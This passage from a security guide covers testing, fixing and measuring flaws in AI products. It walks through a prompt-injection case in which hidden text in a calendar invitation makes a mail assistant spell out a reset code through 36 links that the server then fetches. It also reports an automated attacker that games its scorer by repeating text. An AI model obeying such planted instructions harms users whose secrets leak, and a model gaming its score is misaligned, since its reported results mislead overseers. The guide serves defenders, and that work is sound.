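OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to build a set of specialised agents that run continuously and test systems both with and without a login. The agents should prove that a flaw is exploitable before they report it. Human specialists approve or reject dangerous actions and steer the agents away from dead ends. OpenAI intends the agents to take over most repeatable testing and plans to judge them by flaws fixed, systems covered and scores on its own tests. It wants an engineer who understands the difference between an impressive demonstration and a dependable system.

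Google's red team uses agents to test the company's defenders. Fabian, who leads the team, expects criminals to use agents for speed and volume, and wants to find out whether the defenders can cope. An agent may break in and reach its goal within minutes, before an analyst opens the alert. Defenders also have to tell a hostile agent from the many legitimate ones that employees run.

Fabian advises red teams to build their attacking agent gradually. In each exercise, the team automates one more part of the manual work, such as surveying the target or moving from one computer to another, as a separate subagent. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, then connects the subagents, and after a handful of exercises the team can simulate an attack from beginning to end. He admits that there is still little concrete intelligence on what real attackers have built, so the simulation is partly based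 on guesswork.

The isolation checks for a manual test matter more with an automated attacker, because it can run overnight with nobody there to notice if it contacts an unlisted address.

### Signs that the loop has stopped working

An automated attacker will do whatever raises its score, even if that isn't a real attack. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence trained to ignore commands in data, they scored their program on how likely the model was to print a target phrase. The program learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repetition. This raised the score without revealing anything about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked by hand the attacks they counted as successes. Similarly, if the mail assistant's maker had a model rate how much private data an answer reveals, the attacker might make the assistant fill its answers with invented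 passwords. The final count should include only planted codes that reach the testers' server. If the score rises but no more codes arrive, that is a warning that the attacker is exploiting the scorer.

A simulator can stop matching the product without anyone noticing. Each week, the maker could replay 20 simulated successes on the full test copy. If 16 used to work there and now only six do, the simulator is out of date. To find holes in the product that the simulator lacks, the maker can also run its 24 known attacks in the simulator and investigate any that work only on the test copy. The planted secret should be as long as a real one, because Shi and colleagues found that reset tokens, which averaged 65 characters, were harder to steal than passport numbers of ten characters or fewer.

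A falling success rate can make a product look safer when the attacker has only stopped improving. If the rate drops from 9% in January to 1% in June, the product may be safer, or the attacker may be repeating ideas that the engineers have already dealt with. Some defences also give an attacker such poor feedback that it gets stuck. In eight of the 24 combinations that Shi and colleagues tried on Gemini 2.0, old attacks replayed against a defence did better than attacks developed against it.

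The maker can check whether the attacker has got worse by running the June version against the January product. If it succeeds much less than 9% of the time, it has got worse. If it still succeeds about 9% of the time, the maker doesn't yet know whether it can find anything new. To test that, an engineer reopens the preview leak in a private copy of the product, deletes the matching attacks from the attacker's memory and runs it for two weeks on its normal budget. If it doesn't find the leak, it needs a new method or a stronger model, and the maker shouldn't use its 1% success rate in deciding whether to launch.

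## Getting flaws fixed and checking the fixes

When an outside report, design review or test finds a flaw, an engineer has to fix it. During 2026, AI models made flaws much easier to find, and several large companies now say fixing them is harder than finding them.

### Why fixing became the limit

Microsoft releases its security fixes in a monthly batch. The November 2026 batch fixed 1,094 flaws, according to Microsoft's release notes as cited in Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft averaged around 100 a month a year earlier, and that the company credits AI with helping to find and fix so many more. A slightly broader count, which includes the Edge browser, rose from 206 in June to 622 in July and 1,411 in October, according to IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录*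 (2026). The article's monthly figures for 2026 add up to 5,425, although it gives the total as 5,155. Either total is more than four and a half times the 1,111 for the same months of 2025.

These are counts of fixes, so Microsoft repaired at least some of the flaws it found. Much of the extra work falls on customers, who have to install the fixes.

Better evidence of a bottleneck comes from Patch the Planet, a project in which the security firm Trail of Bits uses OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Its first week produced hundreds of bugs but only 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of that gap is normal for a first week. OpenAI argues that deploying patches is now a more pressing problem than finding flaws, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts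 on Patching Over Discovery* reports. Anthropic said much the same in May, in a statement quoted in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Both companies sell tools for patching, but simple arithmetic also points to a bottleneck.

In the mail assistant maker's quarterly plan, the security team helps with 100 findings. If each fix takes the product engineers 12 hours and they set aside 900 hours a quarter, they fix 75 findings and the other 25 join the backlog. If outside reports double, 152 findings arrive, the engineers still fix 75, and the backlog grows by 77 a quarter. Another test engagement would then mostly add to the backlog, unless it found a flaw worse than those already there.

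The maker can ask for more engineering hours, fix several findings with one change, or leave some unfixed. Leaving some unfixed is less risky than it may seem, because few flaws are known to be exploited. Krebs on Security quotes a software executive's figures that about 95,000 flaws received CVE numbers in 2026 and that, by November, 217 of them (about one in 440) were on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. But the list covers only exploitation that somebody noticed, and it helps little with flaws in the maker's own hosted product, which have no public record.

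### One queue for every finding

If a company keeps bounty reports, test findings and review notes in separate systems, its engineers will fix the same flaw twice while another flaw waits. The alternative is a single queue with one record per flaw. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's Defense Factory process.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint, a short period in which staff drop other work, that involved more than 250 people and covered more than 100 service areas. The company assigned a quarter of its product engineers to it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did much of the investigation and wrote all the patches.

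The first stage is to record which systems exist, what code they run and who looks after them. OpenAI had agents compile this inventory from cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data. It began fixing issues before the inventory was finished, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority ones on the first day. That was sensible, since the worst problems are often already known.

The next step is to remove duplicates. A tester, an outsider and the automated attacker could all report the mail assistant's preview leak in the same week. In that leak, an invitation makes the model write a link containing private mail, and the company's server fetches it. The maker should merge the three records but keep each attack, so that somebody can try all three against the fix. OpenAI paused routing findings to teams until its agents got better at spotting duplicates.

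Engineers will trust the queue only if its findings have been reproduced. At 1Password, which makes a password manager, product security reviewers can mark each finding from the company's AI code reviewer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Scaling security reviews at 1Password* (Barker, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the marks were thumbs-down. People may be quicker to mark a bad finding than a good one, but an engineer who sees that record will soon stop reading the findings. 1Password added a stage that investigates the surrounding code before a finding reaches reviewers.

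OpenAI went further and had agents run the software in isolated environments, each created for a single run and then deleted. Setting up these environments became the bottleneck, because staff had to fix missing dependencies and configuration differences before they could tell whether a flaw had failed to reproduce or the test had never run properly. Chance can also hide a flaw. The preview leak works 7% of the time, so an agent that tries it ten times will miss it in nearly half of cases.

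Each fix then needs an owner. For the preview leak, one team wrote the preview code, another runs the server, and an outside supplier made the model that wrote the link. In such cases, the maker can give the finding to whichever team can stop the harm without relying on the model, here the preview team. The queue should show a date for the fix and a named engineer who has accepted the finding. OpenAI warns in its description that "assignment is not acknowledgment". If no engineer accepts within a day, the head of engineering chooses one.

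### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI published a figure for most stages. All are self-reported, and it gave no total number of findings.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 53 urgent or high-priority issues closed on day one | Nothing; it is a count | How many such issues there were, and whether staff fixed or dismissed them |
| 37% duplicates | Findings | How many findings, and how agents decided that two matched |
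| 19.5% reproduced at runtime | Findings | Whether this means all findings, distinct ones or only those tested |
| 0.81% false positives | Presumably findings that passed the runtime check | Who judged them false, and how |
| 90.6% of ownership assignments accepted | Assignments, after improvements to routing | Whether the team that accepted then fixed the flaw |
| 0.53% of fixes rolled back | Fixes | Whether it counts merged or deployed fixes, and over what period |

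Suppose a company with the same rates starts with 1,000 findings. Removing duplicates leaves 630. If 19.5% of the original 1,000 reproduce, engineers receive 195 confirmed flaws. If the 19.5% applies to the 630 instead, they receive 123, so the first count is over 50% higher. One or two of the confirmed flaws will be false, 12 to 18 will go to the wrong team first, and about one fix will need undoing.

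The other 80.5% aren't necessarily false alarms. They may include flaws in systems that the agents couldn't run, and OpenAI keeps inconclusive results with the finding. OpenAI also doesn't say whether any of the findings were prompt injections, so the figures may cover only ordinary code flaws.

The rollback rate is the easiest metric to misread. Engineers undo a fix when it breaks something people notice, so a patch that breaks nothing but leaves half of the flaw open stays in place.

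In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Cathedral, a young security firm, would join its next sprint. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses and will also check that patches work, according to India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that the firm had recently got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through third-party software, as part of a programme for finding flaws. Having outsiders check fixes is better than having staff check their own, but researchers who use the same models as the staff may miss some of the same flaws. Neither company has announced any results.

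OpenAI's playbook describes a six-week version of the sprint, in which some teams fix urgent exposures from the first week while others build the inventory. It cites Ramp, a finance company whose agents fixed about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing each change. A security team of eight could follow the same order of work, but the most useful part of the playbook for them is the requirement that executives defer other projects. Ten product engineers working for two weeks would give the maker 800 hours, enough to clear 66 findings at 12 hours each.

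### Four kinds of fix for one flaw

The preview leak has more possible fixes than a missing ownership check. An engineer could change the model, the text going in or out, or what the product may do, or could remove the feature. The costs below are illustrative.

| Fix | Cost to the maker | Effect on the leak | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The supplier's work; months of waiting | Lowers the 7% rate by an unknown amount | A new wording, or the next model |
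| Filter invitations for hidden instructions | Five engineer-days, then upkeep and false alarms | Perhaps 7% down to 0.7% | An attacker who tests against the filter |
| Change the design so that the server never fetches links in answers | Three engineer-days; answers lose previews | None of these leaks, whatever the model writes | A later feature that fetches links again |
| Remove previews everywhere | Half a day; every user loses them | The same | Somebody restoring the feature |

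Retraining suits a company that builds its own model, but Google's experience with Gemini suggests that it shouldn't be the only fix. Gemini learned to resist recorded attacks, while new ones still got through. The mail assistant's maker can send the invitation to its model supplier, which might help other customers, but the maker can't promise a date for a fix.

A filter's main drawback is that it blocks genuine messages after release. If users receive 20,000 genuine invitations in a day and the filter blocks 0.5% of them, they miss 100 meeting requests. Loosening the filter brings back some of the leaks.

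The design change looks simple but is easy to get wrong. The tester suggested not previewing links that the model wrote. An engineer might implement this by allowing a preview only if the link appears, character for character, in one of the user's messages. An attacker can still steal the reset code this way, even without knowing it when writing the invitation. The invitation can contain 36 links, one for each letter and digit, and hidden text telling the model to show the ones that spell out the code. Every link passes the check, the server fetches them in order, and the attacker reads the code from the requests.

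The flaw is that the model controls what the server requests, so a complete fix removes link previews from answers. The app can still show previews when the user opens the original message, because the model doesn't choose the links there. The remaining risk, which the threat model already lists, is that an answer includes a link with private data in its URL and the user clicks it.

The maker can combine fixes. It can switch off all previews on the day the tester reports the leak, restore them in original messages a week later, and then decide whether a filter is worth its false alarms. Speed matters most on the first day and durability after that. Permanently removing a feature deserves more consideration than it usually gets, particularly if few people use it.

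### How far to trust patches written by AI

Agents can find flaws and also write patches for them. In August 2026, 1Password published a study of how well two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could patch six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. Each flaw needed changes in several places. For each flaw, the researchers used three environments and nine prompts, and asked each model for 20 patches per combination, for a total of 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have searched for the published fix.

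*1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 patches removed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% removed it but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input. But 49.3% left at least one exploit path open, and most of the few others added a new flaw. The researchers had expected clean fixes more than 67% of the time.

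The models often blocked the demonstrated attack but missed another route to the same code. They succeeded 15.2% of the time when given a wrong explanation of the cause, against 50.4% with no explanation and 65.0% with a correct one, by what seems to be a looser definition of success. A security team that attaches a guess about the cause to each finding could therefore get worse fixes than one that attaches only the evidence.

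Critics have strongly attacked the study, and some of their points are valid. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) points out, citing the paper itself, that the two models graded the patches, including their own, and that their grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time. The Linux maintainers' first fix, which the graders treated as correct, contained a bug. The graders caught this bug in 24 of the 248 patches that reproduced it. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) adds that the paper overlooked closely related academic work.

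The Linux error made the models look better than they were, because bad patches passed as good ones. Other choices in the study probably made them look worse. The flaws were hard, some prompts were deliberately misleading, and 1Password acknowledges that its limits on tools and cost may have held the models back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the test did not include newer models with stronger security skills, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The study also did not compare the models with human engineers. The only human fixes it checked were the maintainers' first fixes in two projects, and both were defective. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, and the study can't show that engineers would have done better. The finding that the models' patches failed to close parallel routes is more reliable, because it comes from reading the patches.

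In a benchmark cited by *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), the best of twelve models fixed five of 23 flaws in Python software, with a patch counted only if the original exploit stopped working. Even that test may be too easy, because one working exploit can't show whether a patch has dealt with the root cause, as Le (2026) argues in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. More detailed instructions and better tools raised success rates on such tests without bringing the patches closer to what the original developers intended. *PatchBench* (2026) warns that models may also have memorised published fixes, which is a good reason to test them on recent flaws.

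None of this contradicts OpenAI's rollback rate of 0.53%, because OpenAI's agents could run the services they were patching and test the results, and people reviewed the consequential changes. The rate also doesn't measure how many patches leave a route open to attackers. The share of deployed fixes that a new attacker can still get past would be more informative, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

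Patches are cheap to generate. Each attempt, including the automated check, cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other, so at a 26% success rate a clean patch costs around $10. Finding the clean patch costs much more. If an engineer spends an hour at £130 reviewing each candidate, it takes about four candidates and £500. Tests that reject bad patches before an engineer sees them therefore save far more than a cheaper model would. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them rather than reading them, with experts as final reviewers.

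For the mail assistant, AI-written patches suit flaws where a test can show whether the fix works, such as the missing ownership check. An agent can add the check to every request handler, and a script can then try each handler with the wrong customer's account. For the preview leak, someone first has to decide that answers shouldn't have previews. An agent asked only to stop the tester's invitation is quite likely to produce the character-for-character check.

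### A merged patch is not a deployed fix

Merging a patch puts it into the company's main copy of the code, but users are still exposed until the company builds a new version and every server runs it. In follow-up checks during the sprint, OpenAI found that some patches its engineers had merged were not running across all its systems. OpenAI's playbook lists treating a merged patch as a finished fix among the common bottlenecks.

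Suppose the mail assistant runs on 40 servers. After the preview fix is merged, the release tool updates the servers in batches, but an unrelated error stops it after 36. The ticket is marked "fixed", but four servers still fetch any link the model writes.

A quick retest will probably miss this. The attack works 7% of the time on an old server and reaches one a tenth of the time, so each attempt in production succeeds 0.7% of the time. A tester who sends the invitation 20 times has an 87% chance of seeing no leak. Sending the application a ready-made answer that contains the dangerous link avoids the model's randomness, but 20 such requests still have a 12% chance of missing all four old servers. The reliable check is to confirm which version each of the 40 servers runs and to send each one the ready-made answer.

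That check covers only the servers, so it misses phone apps that users haven't updated and any separate installation a large customer may have. An engineer could also accidentally undo the fix later by restoring an old configuration. The release tests should catch that, because they already include the ready-made answer.

Delay is more dangerous once a fix is public, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program and work backwards to the flaw. This used to be slow, specialised work. Anthropic notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, and that 16 of 25 such flaws in a 2020 Mandiant analysis took a month or more to exploit. Its researchers have since studied how far language models can speed up the process, and a company shouldn't plan on having a month. The maker's server code is private, which helps, but anyone can download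 its phone app and compare versions.

The finding should stay open until somebody other than the engineer who wrote the fix has retested the live product. OpenAI's overview presents this independent retest as part of the Defense Factory, although the detailed workflow still describes the production check as "proposed". After a small trial, OpenAI had its checks post a comment on confirmed fixes but kept automatic reopening switched off while it worked out how to allow for deployment delays. A check that runs an hour after the merge, before the fix is deployed, would reopen nearly every ticket. The maker can avoid this by starting the retest once every server is running the new version, and can set an alert for deployments that take more than two days.

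### Telling others

Once the fix is running everywhere, the maker has to decide whom to tell. For software that customers install, the maker usually publishes a CVE record, which names the product and the affected versions so that customers can check their own copies. OpenAI reserves a CVE number, shares it with the person who reported the flaw, and lists it publicly only at disclosure.

Hosted AI products don't fit this system well. Users of the mail assistant can't choose their version, and the maker may change the model without changing the application. A record can still be useful, even when customers have nothing to install. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number, CVE-2025-32711, which let other companies refer to the flaw by a common name. For the preview leak, a good record would name the application and the server's unprompted request, because "The model followed hidden instructions" would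 be true of every version and every competitor.

Whether or not the flaw has a number, business customers need to know when it was open and whether anyone exploited it. The maker can search the preview server's logs for links that contain text from users' mail. It should do this before announcing anything, since the results affect both what it tells customers and its legal position.

The maker also has to decide when to publish details of the flaw. Many researchers give a company about 90 days before publishing. The maker can reasonably publish once the retest passes on every server and most phones have the new app, with a deadline agreed with the reporter in case that takes too long.

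When a flaw is in another company's product, such as a leak in the calendar service that supplies the invitations, the AI product's maker becomes the outside reporter. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* is a useful model. A second security engineer reviews a flaw that an OpenAI engineer has found, and a programme manager keeps the records. OpenAI normally reports through the other company's preferred private channel and stays off public issue trackers. It generally doesn't take part in bug bounties.

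The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some reporting compulsory for manufacturers of hardware and software products that are sold in the EU and connect to a device or network. They must report any vulnerability in their products that somebody is actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a product's security, to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

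The Act generally doesn't cover the mail assistant if people use it only through a website. If the maker also offers a phone or desktop app, the app is a product under the Act, and so are the maker's own servers that the app needs to work. Most companies in this position should assume they are covered.

The trigger is narrower than the word "vulnerability" suggests, because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The testers' 21 leaks don't count, and neither does the researcher's attack on her own accounts. Suppose, though, that at 10:00 on a Friday the person on duty finds that an unknown server received eleven customers' reset codes through link previews in October. The law then sets these deadlines:

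| Report | Deadline in the Act | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Saturday, 10:00 |
| Fuller notification, with the nature of the exploit and any measures taken | 72 hours after becoming aware | Monday, 10:00 |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other measure is available | Two weeks after the fix |

For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification instead. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the incident and how they can protect themselves. Since the stolen mail contains personal data, the EU's data protection law separately requires the manufacturer to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place for filing several of the EU's incident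 reports, so the manufacturer should check the current procedure before an incident happens. It should also let whoever is on duty send the early warning without a lawyer's approval, because the first deadline in this example falls on a Saturday morning.

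## Measuring whether the programme works

If the mail assistant's team found 30 flaws last quarter and 45 this quarter, the testers may have improved, the engineers may have written worse code, or the company may have paid for more testing. A quarter without a break-in is also hard to interpret, because attackers may not have tried or may have succeeded unnoticed.

The number of flaws reported depends strongly on how much effort people put into finding them. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's records for the 18 months before the change with those for the six months after it. Confirmed flaws from outsiders rose from about 37 a month to about 50. Tier 0 flaws went from six in 18 months to 20 in six months,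 a tenfold rise in the monthly rate. Worsening code is very unlikely to explain a rise that large.

The same work can also produce several different counts, any of which a manager could truthfully report. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find flaws in mobile apps, lists 77 test configurations in which an agent triggered a flaw, but these involved only 19 distinct flaws. It also lists 23 findings that had not been publicly reported before, 12 of which the apps' maintainers validated.

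Industry totals have the same problem. Prompt injection flaws reported through the bounty platform HackerOne rose by 540% in the year to June 2025, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. HackerOne's chief executive said that companies had expanded their AI security work at nearly three times the previous year's pace, so much of the rise probably came from more people looking.

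### Six measures and how they mislead

Ratios and durations are more reliable measures than counts, if someone defines them in writing before the quarter starts. In the table, a serious flaw is one rated High or Critical.

| Measure | Definition | How it misleads | What to read beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-first share | Serious flaws that staff found before any outsider, out of all serious flaws found | Rises when outsiders stop reporting | Number of outside reports; reward levels |
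| Repeat rate | Findings whose cause the team had already recorded as fixed, out of all findings | Depends on how broadly the team defines a cause | Results of variant searches |
| Time to verified fix | Days from the report until somebody else has retested the live product | Leaves out findings that are still open | Age of the open findings |
| Share of launches reviewed | Launches with a design review, out of all launches | Depends on what the company calls a launch | Log of changes to tools, permissions and domains |
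| Review misses | Findings that an earlier review should have caught, out of all findings in reviewed designs | Every flaw looks obvious afterwards | Opinion of reviewers who don't know the finding |
| Cost per confirmed serious flaw | Rewards, fees and staff time, divided by serious flaws found | Rises as the product gets safer | Flaws that another source also found |

The repeat rate can make a diligent team look careless if it includes variants the team found through its own search. For example, after finding the flaw in calendar invitations, the maker may search for variants and find three more cases with the same cause. The team should count only cases that turn up after it declares the search finished. It also needs a stable definition of a cause, so the maker should follow Sinha and colleagues and record the general type of attack and each specific flaw separately.

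Average repair time can make a team look faster than it is, because it leaves out findings that are still open. Suppose ten findings arrive on the same day, and engineers fix eight of them in five days each and leave two open. The average for closed findings is five days. When the engineers close the other two after 100 days, the average rises to 24, so the team looks worse after clearing its backlog. A more reliable measure is the share of findings with a verified fix within 30 days of the report, counting every finding that is at least 30 days old. In this example, that share is 80% both before and after the team clears the backlog.

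The maker could review all 12 launches on its product calendar and still miss the link previews, because nobody had entered them as a launch. The build log gives a more accurate measure of review coverage. If it shows 40 changes to tools, permissions or permitted domains, and a reviewer looked at 26 of them, coverage is 65%.

It is hard to judge whether a review should have caught a flaw when the judge already knows what the flaw was. The product's maker can give the design, as it stood at the time, to two reviewers who haven't heard of the finding and ask them to list the attack routes. If neither lists the route that exploits the flaw, the original reviewers probably weren't careless, and the team should add a question about it to its review checklist.

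Executives most naturally ask for the cost per flaw. Last quarter, outside reports on the mail assistant cost £35,000 in rewards and about £82,000 in staff time, including time spent on invalid reports. They identified 12 serious flaws, at about £9,700 each. If better design halves the number of serious flaws next quarter and the other reports stay the same, the cost per serious flaw will rise to about £16,000. An executive who watched only this figure might cancel the programme while the product was improving.

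### When the internal-first share rises

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. In the first quarter, the maker learns of 20 serious flaws, of which its staff found eight first (40%). In the second, it learns of 24, of which staff found 18 first (75%). Some of the rise could be luck because the numbers are so small. The Wilson interval is 22% to 61% for the first quarter and 55% to 88% for the second. These intervals barely overlap, so something probably changed, but it may not be the quality of the testing.

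| Quarter | Staff first | Outsiders first | Internal-first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Second, with better testing | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| Second, with outside reports by invitation only | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| Second, with outside reports closed | 8 | 0 | 100% |

In the third row, the testers are no better than before. The share has risen because nine flaws that outsiders would have reported are still in the product, where a criminal can find them. Closing the intake of outside reports altogether would raise the share to 100%.

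This can happen unintentionally, because slow replies, a narrow scope or smaller rewards also reduce outside reports. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that some AI bounty programmes are open only to invited researchers or exclude important AI flaws from their scope. A company with such a programme may have a high internal-first share for AI flaws from the start. Conversely, an increase in rewards like Google's would lower the share even as more flaws got fixed.

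To tell the second row from the third, the maker should count all outside reports, including invalid ones. If outsiders still send about 260 reports a quarter under the same scope and rewards, but their serious finds drop from 12 to six, the testers are probably finding serious flaws first. If reports have dropped to 90, the share proves very little. The maker should also date each outside flaw from when the report arrives. Otherwise, if a report waits a week for triage, a tester who finds the same flaw in the meantime can get the credit.

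### Estimating what nobody has found

None of these measures covers the flaws that nobody has found yet. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They mark and release one batch, then catch a second. If many fish in the second batch carry marks, the first batch must have been a large part of the population. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes how engineers apply the same reasoning to defects that two inspectors find separately.

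Suppose the maker's staff find 40 flaws, outsiders find 25, and ten flaws appear on both lists. Staff therefore found ten of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If the outsiders' finds are a fair sample of all the flaws, then staff have found about 40% of everything, which puts the total at around 100. Chapman's formula corrects this calculation for small samples:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(40+1)(25+1)}{10+1} - 1 \approx 96$$

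The two groups together found 55 distinct flaws (40 plus 25, less the ten that both found), so about 41 remain. Even if every assumption holds, the 95% range for the total is roughly 60 to 130, which leaves between about five and about 75 flaws unfound.

The assumptions seldom all hold, and each failure pushes the estimate in a direction the maker can work out:

| Assumption | How it fails | Estimate of the total |
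|---|---|---|
| Every flaw is equally easy to find | Both groups find the easy ones | Too low |
| The groups search independently | Testers follow up leads from outside reports, or both groups use the same AI model | Too low |
| The groups search the same places | Staff test internal systems while outsiders test the live product | Too high |
| Flaws stay until both groups have looked | Engineers fix what staff found before outsiders arrive | Too high |
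| The product stays the same | New code adds flaws after staff have looked | Too high for the product that staff tested |
| The team matches records correctly | It records one flaw as two | Too high |
| | It merges two flaws into one | Too low |

Matching distorts the estimate most because it depends on judgement. If the triagers decide that only five of the ten shared flaws are the same, the formula gives a total of about 177 flaws, 117 of them unfound. If they instead match five more pairs, it gives about 66, with 16 unfound.

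Many of these problems go away if the maker freezes a copy of the product and has staff and invited outsiders test it over the same two weeks, without seeing each other's findings. Some flaws are still harder to find than others, so the estimate is probably a minimum. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) warns that an estimate for a static codebase may have little value if developers are adding flaws faster than they fix them. It also describes planting flaws on purpose to see what share the testers find. If the maker plants ten in a private copy and its testers find six, their success rate on real flaws may be lower than 60%, because planted flaws are often easier to find.

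Some researchers doubt that there is a total number of vulnerabilities to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that nobody can list all the flaws in modern software and that there will always be more to find. He bases this on Alan Turing's proof that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, and on Rice's theorem, which extends that result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, including whether they have a vulnerability. He recommends investing in fast patching and in systems that survive a flaw. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) claims a formal proof that vulnerabilities in code are infinite, but notes that fewer than 6% are ever exploited.

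Spring's theorems concern programs in general, and an engineer can still check every request handler in one particular product for a missing ownership check. So his argument limits what the overlap estimate means, but doesn't make it worthless. The 41 flaws are those that people like these testers and outsiders could be expected to find with similar effort. The estimate is useful because many attackers are such people, but a criminal with better tools, or with a technique that neither group knows, could find more.

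### What studies of bug bounties have found

The classic evidence on cost comes from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), which examined three years of rewards for the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards over three years | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average per bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
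| Share of patched flaws that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Finifter and colleagues concluded that Chrome's and Firefox's bug bounty programmes compared well with the cost of hiring full-time researchers. According to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, Chrome's programme cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one browser security developer cost about $500 a day. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in Chrome's stable releases, whereas its most prolific internal researcher found 263 such flaws.

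This comparison favours the bounties. The cost per day covers only the rewards, not the staff time spent reading reports, including the worthless ones. In the mail assistant's figures, staff time costs more than twice as much as the rewards. The 371 bounties also went to many people, while one person found the 263 flaws. Even so, the programmes would look reasonable at two or three times the cost, because outsiders bring different habits as well as more hours. Finifter and colleagues also found that most people who earned a reward earned only one.

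Rewards have risen a great deal since 2013. When Google increased its rewards, the average payment for a Tier 0 flaw went from about $7,400 to $16,600. If the higher rewards caused the whole rise in Tier 0 flaws reported, each extra one cost Google about $17,600. Across all flaws, doubling the average reward increased the number reported by only about 20%. Wang and colleagues found that the number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were very productive, and established researchers turned to more valuable targets.

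These results come from Google's own researchers and cover only six months after the change. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, which may account for some of the growth. The average payment rose by 76% even in the comparison programmes, whose published rewards had not changed, so a company shouldn't read much into one year's change in cost per flaw.

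A bounty report is worth most when a criminal would otherwise have found the flaw before the company's staff, and little when staff were about to find it themselves. The nearest published evidence is on how often the same flaw is found independently. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) matched records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% had more than one independent finder. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Google's own automated testing counted as a finder, so these figures include some flaws found by both Google and outsiders.

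Calculated the same way, the overlap in the invented example, ten flaws in 55, is 18%. The real rates probably understate how often people find the same flaw, since nobody reports a flaw after the vendor has fixed it, and criminals don't report the flaws they find. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure, which is a reason to fix a reported flaw quickly even if only one person seems to know about it.

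These figures come from very popular products, mainly browsers, Android and Google's online services, and none is specific to AI. Finifter and colleagues noted that rewards work better for well-known products, so the mail assistant's maker shouldn't expect Chrome's prices. The AI-specific evidence is mostly about rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines how AI companies adapt their bounty and disclosure policies to AI flaws, which, according to the paper, nobody had studied systematically before. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) numerically models how anti-spam measures affect a company's profit, using assumed values rather than records from real programmes. Nobody appears to have published the cost per serious flaw for an AI agent, or the overlap between the flaws found by staff and by outsiders.

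### Comparing attack success rates

A company that tests an AI product will also have attack success rates, which look more scientific than its other metrics but are easy to compare wrongly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing them. The tests must be designed to measure the same thing, and each must measure it accurately. AI researchers often make comparisons that break these conditions, much like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

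In one published study, an attack called Generation Exploitation had an 89% success rate, compared with 31% for an established attack, GCG, on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each harmful request (eight under each of 49 model settings) and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while GCG got only one response. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

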